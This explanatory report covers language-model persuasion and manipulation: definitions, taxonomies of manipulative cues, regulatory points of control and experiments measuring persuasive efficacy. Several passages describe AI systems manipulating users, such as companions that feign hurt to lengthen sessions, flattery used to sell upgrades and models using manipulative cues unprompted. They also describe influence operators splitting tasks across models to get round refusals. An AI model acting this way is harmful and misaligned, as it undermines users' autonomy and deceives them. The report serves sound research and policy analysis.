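# Which persuasion and targeting capabilities of language models should be restricted

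## What counts as persuasion, manipulation and targeting, and where can a restriction act?

People now ask language models, which are AI systems that produce text, about medicine, money, politics and their private lives. The answers can change what someone believes or does. Doctors, advertisers and political candidates have long tried to change minds too, and most societies restrict only some of their methods. For example, a shop may call its coffee the best in town but may not lie about what is in the tin. In the early 2020s, once language models could write text that readers might mistake for a person's work, people began to debate whether developers or governments should set similar limits for them.

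### Terms

*Persuasion* is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication. A daughter who talks her father into a hearing test is persuading him, and the term doesn't imply that she did anything wrong. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in this broad sense and divides persuasion into two kinds. *Rational persuasion* relies on reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject, as when a pharmacist explains that the cheaper tablet contains the same drug and points to the label. *Manipulation* bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, as when a friend sulks until you cancel your other plans.

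*Deception* means deliberately causing a false belief, and it is one kind of manipulation. For example, a man selling a used car says it has never been in an accident, knowing that it has. Much manipulation involves no false belief, as when a friend openly sulks to get their way. *Coercion* falls outside persuasion because it takes away the choice, as when a landlord threatens to change the locks unless the tenant signs.

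*Targeting* is choosing whom to address, by their traits, views or vulnerabilities. A clinic that sends its flu-jab reminder only to patients over 65 is targeting. *Tailoring* is changing the message to fit the person or group, as when the clinic writes one letter for patients who fear needles and another for patients who forget appointments. Usage varies between fields. Niederdeppe, Boyd and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies for Effective Public Health Communication in a Complex Information Environment*, use "tailoring" only for messages individualised to one person and "targeting" for messages written for a subgroup. The broader sense of tailoring is more useful for thinking about restrictions because it separates the choice of audience from the choice of wording.

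An *influence operation* is an organised effort to sway an audience while hiding who is behind it or how it is coordinated. A restaurant owner whose staff post forty glowing reviews under invented names is running a very small one. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) applies the term whether the message is true or false and whoever sends it, so it covers a government that pays people to pose as locals and post accurate statistics. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses a similar definition, based on hidden identity or intentions. Some operations flood a conversation with other material so that an awkward story gets less attention, without trying to convince anyone.

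Philosophers have not agreed on where manipulation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families (bypassing reason, trickery, pressure) and finds ordinary cases that are a problem for each. Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out nagging, which is obvious, while defining it as any non-rational influence takes in graphic pictures of a smoker's lungs and dressing up for a job interview. The entry reports the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that the law can manage with an approximate definition that picks out the forms worth regulating. Rule-writers probably can't hope for more than that, so people will disagree about which borderline cases a ban on "manipulation" covers.

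Official wording can be even looser. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) includes a definition of harmful manipulation that covers strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour "through persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". Persuasion is neutral, deception is a wrong, and targeting is a way of choosing an audience, so only the word "distortion" separates harmful manipulation from acceptable influence.

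### Early statements of the worry

One of the first extended treatments was *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post that Beth Barnes wrote when GPT-3 was a leading model. Barnes did not think that existing propaganda worked very well. She argued that people evolved to resist manipulation because our ancestors had much to lose from being easily fooled, so short messages from untrusted strangers should rarely change anyone's mind about anything important. She was concerned about AI companions and assistants because they could spend thousands of hours with a person. Friends and spouses shape each other's views over that much time, but no campaign can afford to hire people to provide it.

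Barnes also thought the technology would be easy to train and tempting to sell. She calculated that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations in which paid testers talk to a model and then report their opinions. Even without intending it, a company that trains its model on simple customer feedback will tend to get one that tells people what they want to hear. Her standard for "highly competent persuasion" was demanding. After being warned that an AI may be lying to them and talking to it for as long as they like, half of people would have to come away trusting it above other sources. She gave a 15% chance that this would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and 30% each for a persuasive companion and a persuasive assistant, though she called these numbers "very made-up".

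In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Burtell and Woodside defined AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, deliberately leaving out intent. Their example was Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, although nobody at Google had meant it to convince him. They listed advantages that a machine has over a human persuader: it can draft many replies and send the most effective, it does not tire, and it has no reputation to protect. The handicaps they listed include the lack of a body and many people's distrust of new technology. They most feared a society whose beliefs depend on the few people who run the systems, or on which beliefs make users more profitable.

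Goldstein and colleagues, whose work grew out of an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts, worried more narrowly that propagandists would use models to write more text, at lower cost, for more audiences. Investigators often caught such campaigns by finding the same text under different names, which becomes harder if a model words every post differently.

### What "capability" runs together

The phrase "persuasive capability" tends to obscure the differences between these worries. Barnes's trust test concerns *efficacy*, or how much a model changes beliefs or behaviour when it tries. The example of a companion that flatters because flattery earned good ratings concerns *propensity*, or how often a model attempts persuasion or uses manipulative techniques in given conditions. The propagandist example concerns *use*, which depends on the person giving the instructions.

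A model's propensity to manipulate and its efficacy can vary independently. A chatbot that pleads with its users every night not to log off, but never persuades any of them to stay, has a high propensity to manipulate and no efficacy. Another model might never volunteer an opinion but write very persuasive fundraising letters on request. Those letters could be sent for a real cancer charity or a fake one, and nothing inside the model would differ.

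Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, build their tests on the first part of this distinction. They measure propensity by counting manipulative cues in what the model writes, and efficacy by comparing people who talked to the model with people who read static information. They tie propensity to *process harm*, the wrong in how someone influences a person regardless of the result, and efficacy to *outcome harm*, the damage that follows when the influence succeeds. They chose the name "persuasive efficacy" over "manipulative efficacy" because fair arguments, as well as tricks, can change a person's mind, so a high efficacy score alone is not evidence of manipulation.

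A restriction can apply to how effectively a model persuades, whether it manipulates unprompted, or how customers use it. Limiting efficacy, the main concern of developers' capability thresholds, weakens the model for honest fundraisers and fraudsters alike. Training a model not to manipulate of its own accord protects its ordinary users but does little about a customer who orders manipulative text and sends it to someone else. Restricting use requires someone who can find out what customers are doing.

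### One skill, many purposes

People often want to be persuaded. El-Sayed and colleagues point to weight management and educational coaching, where customers pay to be pressured. Even there, a single conversation can mix fair and unfair methods. In their example, a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. A rule that stopped the coach from persuading would prevent the appeal to health benefits as well as the shaming.

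A model that helps health workers fit their messages to an audience's culture will also help foreign propagandists do so. *Disseminating Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads* concerns advertisements for Somali American adolescents, and it describes health programmes that adopt their audience's way of speaking, even naming skills after popular hip-hop songs. Propagandists also try to sound like their audience, and have often done it badly. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran accounts that posed as Black Americans, and Goldstein and colleagues note that a misused idiom or an odd apostrophe can give such accounts away.

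Burtell and Woodside considered a complete ban on persuasive AI but thought the drawbacks too great, because almost anything can persuade. The Thai government, for example, supports Thai restaurants abroad partly to improve diners' opinion of Thailand. A ban broad enough to work would cover a large share of all AI, and a narrower one would be full of loopholes. They also considered limiting the strongest systems to a few trusted governments and companies, but doubted that rival countries would accept each other as trustworthy. If only commercial firms lost access, persuasive power might shift to states and criminals.

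### Where a restriction can act

If the skill itself is so hard to restrict, the alternative is to look at what else a harmful use requires. Goldstein and colleagues did this for propaganda, which requires a model that writes realistic text, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the output, and an audience that the output can sway. They assessed possible measures at each of these stages for technical feasibility, social feasibility, downside risk and impact, and found none that would be enough by itself. The last stage calls more for helping the audience than for restricting anyone, though media-literacy campaigns may also teach people to distrust accurate reporting. The other stages, expanded to cover products such as companions, give seven points at which someone can impose a limit.

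| Point | Who acts | What the limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | What the model can do and tends to do |
| Refusals | Developer, through the model's behaviour | Which requests the model carries out |
| Usage policy | Developer | What customers may do with the model |
| Account monitoring | Developer | Who keeps access |
| Product design | Developer, or a company building on the model | How people meet the model, and what the product rewards |
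| Distribution | Social media platforms and publishers | How far a message travels, and under whose name |
| Law | Legislators, regulators and courts | Any of the above, with penalties |

Training is the earliest point at which a restriction can act. Goldstein and colleagues observe that the surest measure would be not to build large models, but in 2023 they already thought this extremely unlikely. Developers can instead train models for accuracy. But a model that never stated a falsehood could still select and slant facts, and a skilled user might persuade people better with it than with one that often lied. Changing one developer's model also does not affect any other model.

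Refusals have the same weakness. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different companies' models for different parts of the work, so one model's refusal does not necessarily end the project.

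A usage policy, the developer's published rules for customers, matters only as far as someone enforces it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for breaking its rules, including for scams and hacking. Monitoring can catch activity that refusals would miss, because much of the work in an influence operation involves no persuasion. In one case from OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the accounts used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas, but they also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and for help extracting usernames from text. A marketing assistant might make the same technical requests. The pattern across requests looks suspicious, but the developer can see it only by monitoring what customers do.

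Product design matters most for the risk that Barnes described, in which the product itself does the persuading. Burtell and Woodside discuss Xiaoice, a companion chatbot whose makers optimised it for conversational turns per session. A company could optimise for something else, keep paid recommendations out of the conversation, or remind users that they are talking to a machine, although people who know that can still be persuaded.

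Once someone posts a model's message, platforms decide how far it spreads. They can require proof that a real person is behind an account, though determined operators often get around this, and they can label material whose origin they know. Goldstein and colleagues stress that without the developer's help, a platform will struggle to tell whether a campaign uses a language model at all. Platforms may be entirely unable to act on messages in encrypted chat groups.

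Law can act at any of these points without mentioning a model's abilities. The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 requires each political advertisement to carry a label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor and discloses any targeting. This applies whether a person or a model wrote the text. The regulation defines targeting as the use of personal data to single people out or exclude them. In the three months before an election, the sponsor must also be an EU citizen, a resident with the right to vote in that election, or an organisation based in the EU and free of foreign control. The rules have applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. They do not cover political opinions that people express in a personal capacity. They also seem not to cover a chatbot that argues for a party in private conversation, with no sponsor or campaign behind it.

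Older consumer law may fit badly for a different reason. The US Federal Trade Commission does not evaluate "puffery", such as a claim to be the best product ever, presumably because buyers know to discount it from an advertiser. Burtell and Woodside suspect that people would take the same claim much more seriously from a personal assistant they trust.

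## Which influence techniques are classed as harmful, and why?

Anyone who wants to ban manipulation, or train it out of a model, has to say which techniques they mean. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, classified these techniques in detail in 2024, and the company later based its manipulation tests on their classification. It sorts techniques by how they affect a person's reasoning, so it is subject to some old disagreements among philosophers about what manipulation is.

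### How the 2024 classification works

A model's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to persuade someone by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Neither definition depends on the model's intent, so a rater can apply both to a transcript. Rational persuasion also requires that the audience can follow the reasons. A mortgage adviser who piles up technical terms until a confused client signs is manipulating that client, even if every term is accurate.

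People sometimes notice manipulation while it is happening. El-Sayed and colleagues use the bioethicist J. S. Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between influence that bypasses reason and influence that counters it. Slow music that makes shoppers linger bypasses their reason, because they don't notice its effect. Waving a cigarette in front of someone who quit last week counters her reason, because it makes her want to smoke even though she knows what is going on.

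On their view manipulation always does process harm, because it damages the person's autonomy, and rational persuasion never does. Either can do outcome harm. Good arguments might convince a babysitter to cook a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to. El-Sayed and colleagues list eight kinds of harm that can follow from persuasion:

- **Economic:** personalised scams cost people their pensions.
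- **Physical:** a user follows a model's mistaken treatment plan and doesn't see a doctor.
- **Environmental:** a model talks farmers into using an unsafe pesticide.
- **Psychological:** a chatbot keeps agreeing with a struggling user that nobody understands him, and he never seeks professional help.
- **Sociocultural:** a romantic companion persuades a user that nobody else cares for her as much as it does.
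- **Political:** a voting-advice chatbot steers a user towards a candidate who opposes one of the user's core values.
- **Privacy:** a user gives away passwords.
- **Autonomy:** a user leans on a model for decisions about jobs and partners until he loses the habit of making them.

Developers' rules already dealt mostly with outcomes, such as by forbidding text that might encourage self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on the process of persuasion, partly because outcomes vary so much between people. A chatbot that persuades its users to count calories may help one of them reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. They add that long two-way conversations give more opportunities for subtle influence, that people agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than on which outcomes are bad, and that developers can start working on process harm immediately. They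 also expect manipulated people to make worse choices, so reducing process harm would reduce outcome harm too.

They divide persuasion into six mechanisms, the psychological processes by which it works, and name model features that contribute to each. The aim is to find places where a developer could intervene.

| Mechanism | Some contributing features | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human, claiming false expertise, producing realistic fakes without a label | Higher |
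| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, scapegoating, threats, gaslighting (making people doubt their own sense of reality) | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | Saying "I", having a human name, simulating emotion | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, flattery, agreeing with whatever the user thinks | Intermediate |
| Alteration of choice environment | Setting defaults, framing a choice as a loss, leaving out relevant facts | Intermediate |
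| Personalisation | Remembering earlier messages, adapting to the user's views, mood or personality | Lower |

Personalisation comes last because it does not by itself interfere with a person's reasoning. A model that recommends the train to one traveller for its speed and to another for its low emissions gives each a relevant reason. But personalisation can make other techniques more effective, as when a model uses fearmongering on someone prone to anxiety. The ranking therefore shows which techniques are wrong in themselves, and it could badly mislead a developer who took it as a ranking of overall danger.

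El-Sayed and colleagues describe the order as inexact and invite others to contest it. The entry for trust and rapport could be contested, since it relies on their premise that AI systems have no emotions or other mental states, so any show of warmth risks deceiving the user. The evidence is also indirect in places, because much of the research they cite on manipulative strategies is about how people influence one another.

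### The eight cues

To measure manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a shorter list of eight cues that a rater could look for in each reply. They chose the cues after consulting outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The examples here are invented.

| Cue | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel that they have acted wrongly or harmed others, by doing something or by failing to | Telling a user that children will go hungry because she kept her £10 |
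| Appeal to fear | Stirring up excessive negative emotion by exaggerating a danger or inventing one | Telling a healthy 30-year-old that he'll probably have a heart attack if he skips a supplement |
| Othering and maligning | Dividing people into an in-group and an out-group with bad traits, or unfairly blaming one group | Blaming a town's whole housing shortage on a few refugee families |
| Doubt about one's environment | Undermining confidence in information from the people and institutions around the person | Suggesting that a user's doctor, sister and newspaper are all hiding something |
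| Doubt about one's perception | Making someone question their own memory, abilities or point of view | Insisting that a user agreed to a subscription yesterday when he didn't |
| False promises | Offering a reward that the speaker cannot ensure and that is very unlikely to arrive | Guaranteeing that a fund will double in a year |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow the norms of another person, a group or society | Telling a teenager that all her friends would laugh at her choice |
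| False urgency or scarcity | Rushing someone by stressing a time limit or short supply | Saying that a year-round offer ends at midnight |

Most of these eight cues come from the "manipulative strategies" row of the earlier table. None covers flattery, selective evidence, fake expertise or pretending to be human, though El-Sayed and colleagues put deception in their highest risk group. A model could therefore mislead someone throughout a conversation without showing any of the cues.

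Several definitions also depend on words such as "excessive" and "unfairly", which a rater can't apply without knowing the facts. To judge whether a flood warning is exaggerated, for example, they would need to know the state of the river. By contrast, the definition of the cue for doubt about one's environment doesn't require the doubt to be unjustified. Read literally, it covers a model that warns a pensioner not to believe a caller who says he's from the bank.

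Raters agreed less on hard cases than on clear ones. An automated rater matched experts' labels about 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched ordinary human raters only 57% of the time on harder cases. A few experts then labelled some of the harder cases. They agreed with the automated rater only slightly more often than chance would predict, and with the ordinary raters no more often than chance.

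Early evidence is mixed on whether manipulation makes people easier to persuade. In conversations about public policy, Akbulut and colleagues found that participants were less likely to shift towards the model's position when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on the person's environment. These are only correlations, and a model may be more likely to appeal to fear when someone is already resisting. But they give little support to the idea that a developer can infer outcome harm from a count of manipulative cues.

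### Hidden influence, mistakes and pressure

The 2024 classification draws on competing philosophical accounts. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, covert influence on someone's decisions that targets and exploits their vulnerabilities. (Susser later co-wrote the classification.) Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. In one of the paper's examples, someone who wants the house cleaned lies to their partner that their mother is coming to visit. People who discover such a trick feel played, because they did not understand why they were acting as they did. Susser and colleagues argue that once we can see an influence, we can take it into account like any other.

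Susser and colleagues reply to the objection that some manipulation is open. They suspect that someone who guilt-trips openly usually meant to hide the strategy and failed. That may be true of some guilt trips, but it is hard to believe of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a teenager who nags for a new phone.

Robert Noggle, the philosopher who wrote that encyclopedia entry, focuses on the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. In his view, there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. To manipulate someone is to try to make their attitudes fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he gives Othello false beliefs and groundless jealousy. Supporters of this approach disagree about whose standards count. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered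 Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's account as centred on the influencer because it depends on whether the influencer regards the resulting attitude as faulty. On this account, someone who frightens people with false claims about phone masts isn't manipulating them if he sincerely thinks they ought to be afraid.

Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced she needs it, but takes it to keep on good terms with him. This account explains nagging and sulking well but explains lying poorly, so most of its supporters apply it to only some kinds of manipulation.

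Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure does not explain what the two have in common. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* similarly criticises "laundry list" definitions in digital ethics, which it says are hard to turn into design or policy advice. In *The Mistake Account of Manipulation*, Noggle (2026) argues that trickery and pressure both work by getting someone to make a mistake. Under pressure, the mistake is to act against one's own better judgement, as when a parent buys a phone while still thinking it a bad idea. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that pressure works this way and thinks that no strict definition is possible, only a cluster of features that clear cases share.

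The wrongness of manipulation is also more disputed than El-Sayed and colleagues suggest. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons why it is wrong. Manipulation fails to respect a person's agency, and it substitutes an outsider's choices for those of the person who probably knows most about their own life. The first reason resembles process harm, while the second explains why bad outcomes are likely. Cohen, however, thinks manipulation is not even typically bad, because people so often use it to smooth over awkwardness. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a manipulated person can remain fully autonomous, so anyone who thinks that online manipulation takes away people's autonomy needs to test that claim. If that is right, El-Sayed and colleagues can't establish by definition that every manipulative output harms autonomy.

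### Four hard cases

Suppose a chatbot tells a smoker his true odds of dying from smoking and describes what emphysema feels like, to frighten him into quitting. On the hidden-influence account this is not manipulation, because he can see what the chatbot is doing. On Noggle's account it isn't either, because his fear is proportionate to the danger. It would be manipulation if the chatbot made him terrified of having once stood near a smoker. On the pressure account it is manipulation only if the chatbot penalizes him for continuing to smoke, perhaps by turning cold. El-Sayed and colleagues are less clear. They list the stimulation of negative emotions as a manipulative strategy, with exaggerated fear as only one example, but the later cue requires exaggeration or invention, so the truthful warning would not meet it.

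Suppose a tenants' group asks a model for a two-page brief in favour of rent control, and the model accurately cites only the studies that support it. This one-sided brief applies no pressure. Its influence is not hidden if it appears under the group's name, because readers expect advocacy, but presenting it as a neutral summary would conceal its purpose. On Noggle's account, the brief is manipulative if the writer leaves out facts that the writer itself considers important, so that readers attend to the wrong things. The 2024 classification supports either verdict, since the brief offers relevant facts but also cherry-picks them. None of the eight cues covers it. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, both the models' arguments and the cards that the control group read on screen were one-sided by design, so the cues measure what a model adds to an existing slant.

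The accounts divide differently over *flattery*. Suppose a chatbot calls a user's weak business plan brilliant, then recommends the paid version of the app. On Noggle's account this is manipulation, because it gives the user a false belief and unearned pride, and the summary of his book *Manipulation* (2025) lists flattery among its ordinary examples. On the hidden-influence account it is manipulation only if the user fails to see the sales tactic, and on the pressure account it isn't manipulation at all. If the plan is good and the chatbot praises it for the same commercial reason, the user's pride is no longer mistaken, but the motive is still just as hidden. El-Sayed and colleagues define flattery as insincere praise and place it in their intermediate group.

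The most important case for language models may be influence without a clear intention. A company trains a companion chatbot to keep people talking, and it learns to sound hurt when users say goodnight, though nobody asked for that. Taken strictly, none of the three accounts applies to the model, because Susser and colleagues require intention, Noggle requires an attempt, and writers on pressure usually mean something deliberate. The encyclopedia entry describes ways to loosen the requirement. Michael Klenk, for example, counts influence as manipulative when the influencer doesn't care whether its method shows people real reasons. Another option is to blame the designers for taking too little care.

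AI researchers have tried to define intention without assuming a mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes a system's incentives, its intent, how covert it is, and the harm it does. A system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward usually depends on what they do. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses a functional test, under which a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. An AI companion that sounds hurt whenever a user says goodnight, and so lengthens its sessions, might pass that test, but a single odd remark would not be enough.

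El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the problem of intent by defining manipulation through a model's outputs. That seems the better choice for a restriction meant to protect users, since the harm to them is the same whatever the model intended. It is also a stricter standard than we usually apply to people. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that a stricter standard is right for AI-generated content.

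### Technique, content or consequence

With a rule based on technique, a developer can check for violations before release, in any conversation on any subject. But the rule allows fair methods to be used for bad ends. For example, accurate facts and sound reasoning about an unguarded warehouse might persuade someone to rob it. The rule can also forbid too much. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Most philosophers would allow that, even if they think something about it is still wrong. A list of techniques will also be incomplete, as El-Sayed and colleagues say of theirs.

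One can also class persuasion by its *content*, meaning the claim or action that a message argues for. A ban on text that encourages self-harm does this, and the Attempt-to-Persuade benchmark, which tests whether models will argue for a given claim, groups its topics by how harmful they are. Content is often easier to judge than technique when nearly everyone condemns the cause. But a content rule can miss a scammer's message that only argues for calling the bank back. It also doesn't cover a chatbot that lies to a user about the user's own memory to get him to eat more vegetables. On political questions, deciding which positions count as harmful also means taking a side.

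Classing persuasion by its *consequences* comes closest to what most people worry about. The EU's AI Act includes such a condition, banning manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A consequence test exempts trivial sales patter, but it also misses failed attempts and manipulation that happens to benefit its target, and it is hard to apply in advance. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause participants significant harm to see whether a model would, so their study measured small changes in belief and small sums of money. Measuring small effects was also meant to catch harms that are slight for each person but large across a society.

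Harms of that last sort may fall outside all three kinds of rule. Suppose the rent-control brief reaches ten million voters in the week before a referendum. It contains none of the eight cues, argues for a lawful policy, and leaves no individual reader noticeably worse off. It could still decide the vote, and people disagree about whether that would be a harm or just a successful campaign.

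## How is a model's persuasive and manipulative power tested?

The direct way to measure how many votes the rent-control brief would change is to show it to people and record their views before and after, since nobody could tell just by reading it. Such experiments are slow and expensive, so developers and academics also use cheaper tests, in which another model plays the person being persuaded or grades the text. A restriction that depends on a test score is only as reliable as the test, and some of the cheaper tests partly measure things other than persuasion.

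### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a typical version of the experiment with British participants. It has five steps:

1. Each participant rates their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100.
2. Software assigns the participant to a group at random, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance.
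3. In the treatment group, a persuader argues for the statement in a text chat. These chats had between 2 and 10 turns and typically took 14 minutes.
4. The participant rates the same statement again.
5. The researchers compare the final ratings with those of a control group that nobody tried to persuade.

The control group is necessary because ratings change even without persuasion. Someone who answers 62 may answer 57 fifteen minutes later for no particular reason, and someone else may guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly. If the treatment group ends at an average of 61 and the control group at 51, the effect is 10 percentage points.

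An average can obscure large differences between participants. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked participants for a new rating after every message from the model. In the 84 conversations that they sorted by pattern, about half of the participants barely changed their ratings. The rest ended about 44 points closer to the model's position, usually after a large early shift that partly reversed.

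### What the control group does

If the control group does nothing between the two ratings, the measured effect includes other effects of the session, such as the novelty of chatting with a machine. Many researchers therefore have the control group chat about something neutral. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), control participants talked to a chatbot about travel. Half of that study's topics concerned people's dealings with AI chatbots, so a chat on any subject might have changed participants' views on those topics.

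Static text is a tougher comparison. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people's opinions 2.94 points (41%) further than a 200-word message by the same model. That implies the message moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. The 10-point figure measures the model's full effect on opinions, while the difference of about 3 points measures how much conversation adds to a written message.

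Researchers can also compare the model with human persuaders. In the British experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the same AI conversations had an effect of about 13 points compared with a neutral chat, 8.2 compared with ordinary people recruited online, and 4.6 compared with elite competitive debaters.

The best comparison depends on what the model would replace. A campaign that would otherwise post leaflets gains only the difference in effect between a chat and a leaflet, while a fraudster who could never have afforded to hire anyone gains the chat's whole effect. When the outcome is a purchase, the baseline can be chance. Participants in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) chose among five books, so they would have picked the sponsored one 20% of the time at random. They actually picked it between 22.4% and 61.1% of the time, depending on the condition.

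### Percentage points and odds ratios

Some studies report how many people changed sides instead of how far the average moved. The Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues provide a real example. It concerns people who began on the opposite side of a policy question from the one argued to them:

| | Changed sides | Did not | Share who changed | Odds of changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
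| Read information cards | 174 | 379 | 31.5% | 174 ÷ 379 = 0.46 |
| Talked to the model | 232 | 276 | 45.7% | 232 ÷ 276 = 0.84 |

The effect in percentage points is 45.7 minus 31.5, or 14.2. The *odds ratio* is one group's odds divided by the other's, which gives 1.83. An odds ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards.

The share who changed sides rose by 45%, though the odds ratio of 1.83 could be misread as "83% more likely". The same ratio can also describe a tiny effect. If 2% of the card readers had changed sides, it would mean that 3.6% of the model's group did, a difference of 1.6 percentage points.

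The number of people counted as changing sides also depends on where the researchers set the dividing point. Akbulut and colleagues set it at 50 on the 100-point scale, so a participant who moved from 49 to 51 counted as having changed sides, while one who moved from 5 to 45 did not.

### Beliefs and actions

People who report a changed attitude may not act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to get British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. One experiment compared 15 combinations of model and prompt, and another compared eight persuasion strategies. The correlation between a condition's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. With so few conditions, the researchers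 could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, a developer who measures only attitudes can't assume that the most convincing model is also the best at getting people to act.

Ratings also rely on honest answers. Participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear, and Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questioning can itself change the answers. One check is to follow up with participants later, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did after five to ten months. They found a much smaller but still detectable effect, which they consider hard to explain as mere politeness or inattention.

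### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues measured participants' beliefs and actions together with the model's conduct. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). They tested Gemini 3 Pro, and Google used the same methods in its safety report on that model.

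About a third of the participants read information cards. The others talked for at least five exchanges with a model that the researchers had given a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy. In the *explicit steering* condition, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative cues. In the *non-explicit steering* condition, they gave it the goal without any such cues and told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone.

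The policy studies covered disputes such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places. Afterwards, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about £3 to a campaign group. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser, and either keep an extra £1 or stake it on their chosen strategy. In the health studies, participants chose between two supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer risks, and could ask for advice or trade some of their bonus for a trial pack. The researchers invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups, and ended each session with a debriefing and a compulsory quiz.

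The table gives odds ratios relative to the cards, with explicit steering before the slash and non-explicit steering after it. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79* |
| Moved further in their original direction | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04* / 0.73 |
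| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20* / 1.16* | 1.07* / 1.05* |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25* / 1.25* | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16* / 1.02* |

The model changed beliefs more than behaviour. It had the most influence in finance and the least in health. In health, people who talked to the model under non-explicit steering were less likely than people who read cards to become more confident in their original choice.

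Part of the gap between domains comes from the cards. Only 17% of card readers in finance moved substantially further in their original direction, compared with 58% in health. With explicit steering, the model's figures were 49% in finance and 59% in health. The model therefore looks much more powerful in finance, even though a smaller share of people moved that way there. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards worked unusually well because they were written as focus-group reviews, whereas the finance cards gave analysts' opinions. They also note that participants found the model repetitive and less helpful on health, perhaps because of its safety training.

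In the policy conversations, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, so the model sometimes manipulated without being told to. Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues but made no significant difference to any of the four policy outcomes. This comparison is better evidence than the mixed correlations between individual cues and belief change, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. They calculated the correlations without correcting for the number of tests, and revised them after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. In finance and health, explicit steering sometimes persuaded more people, but the researchers did not count cues there because they had checked their automated rater only on policy conversations.

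Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more willing to commit money in the policy and health studies, but fewer of them became more confident in their original views. These comparisons pooled the experimental conditions, so they don't show whether the AI had a different effect in India or whether people there answered differently in general. Even so, the differences make it risky to assume that a British result holds elsewhere.

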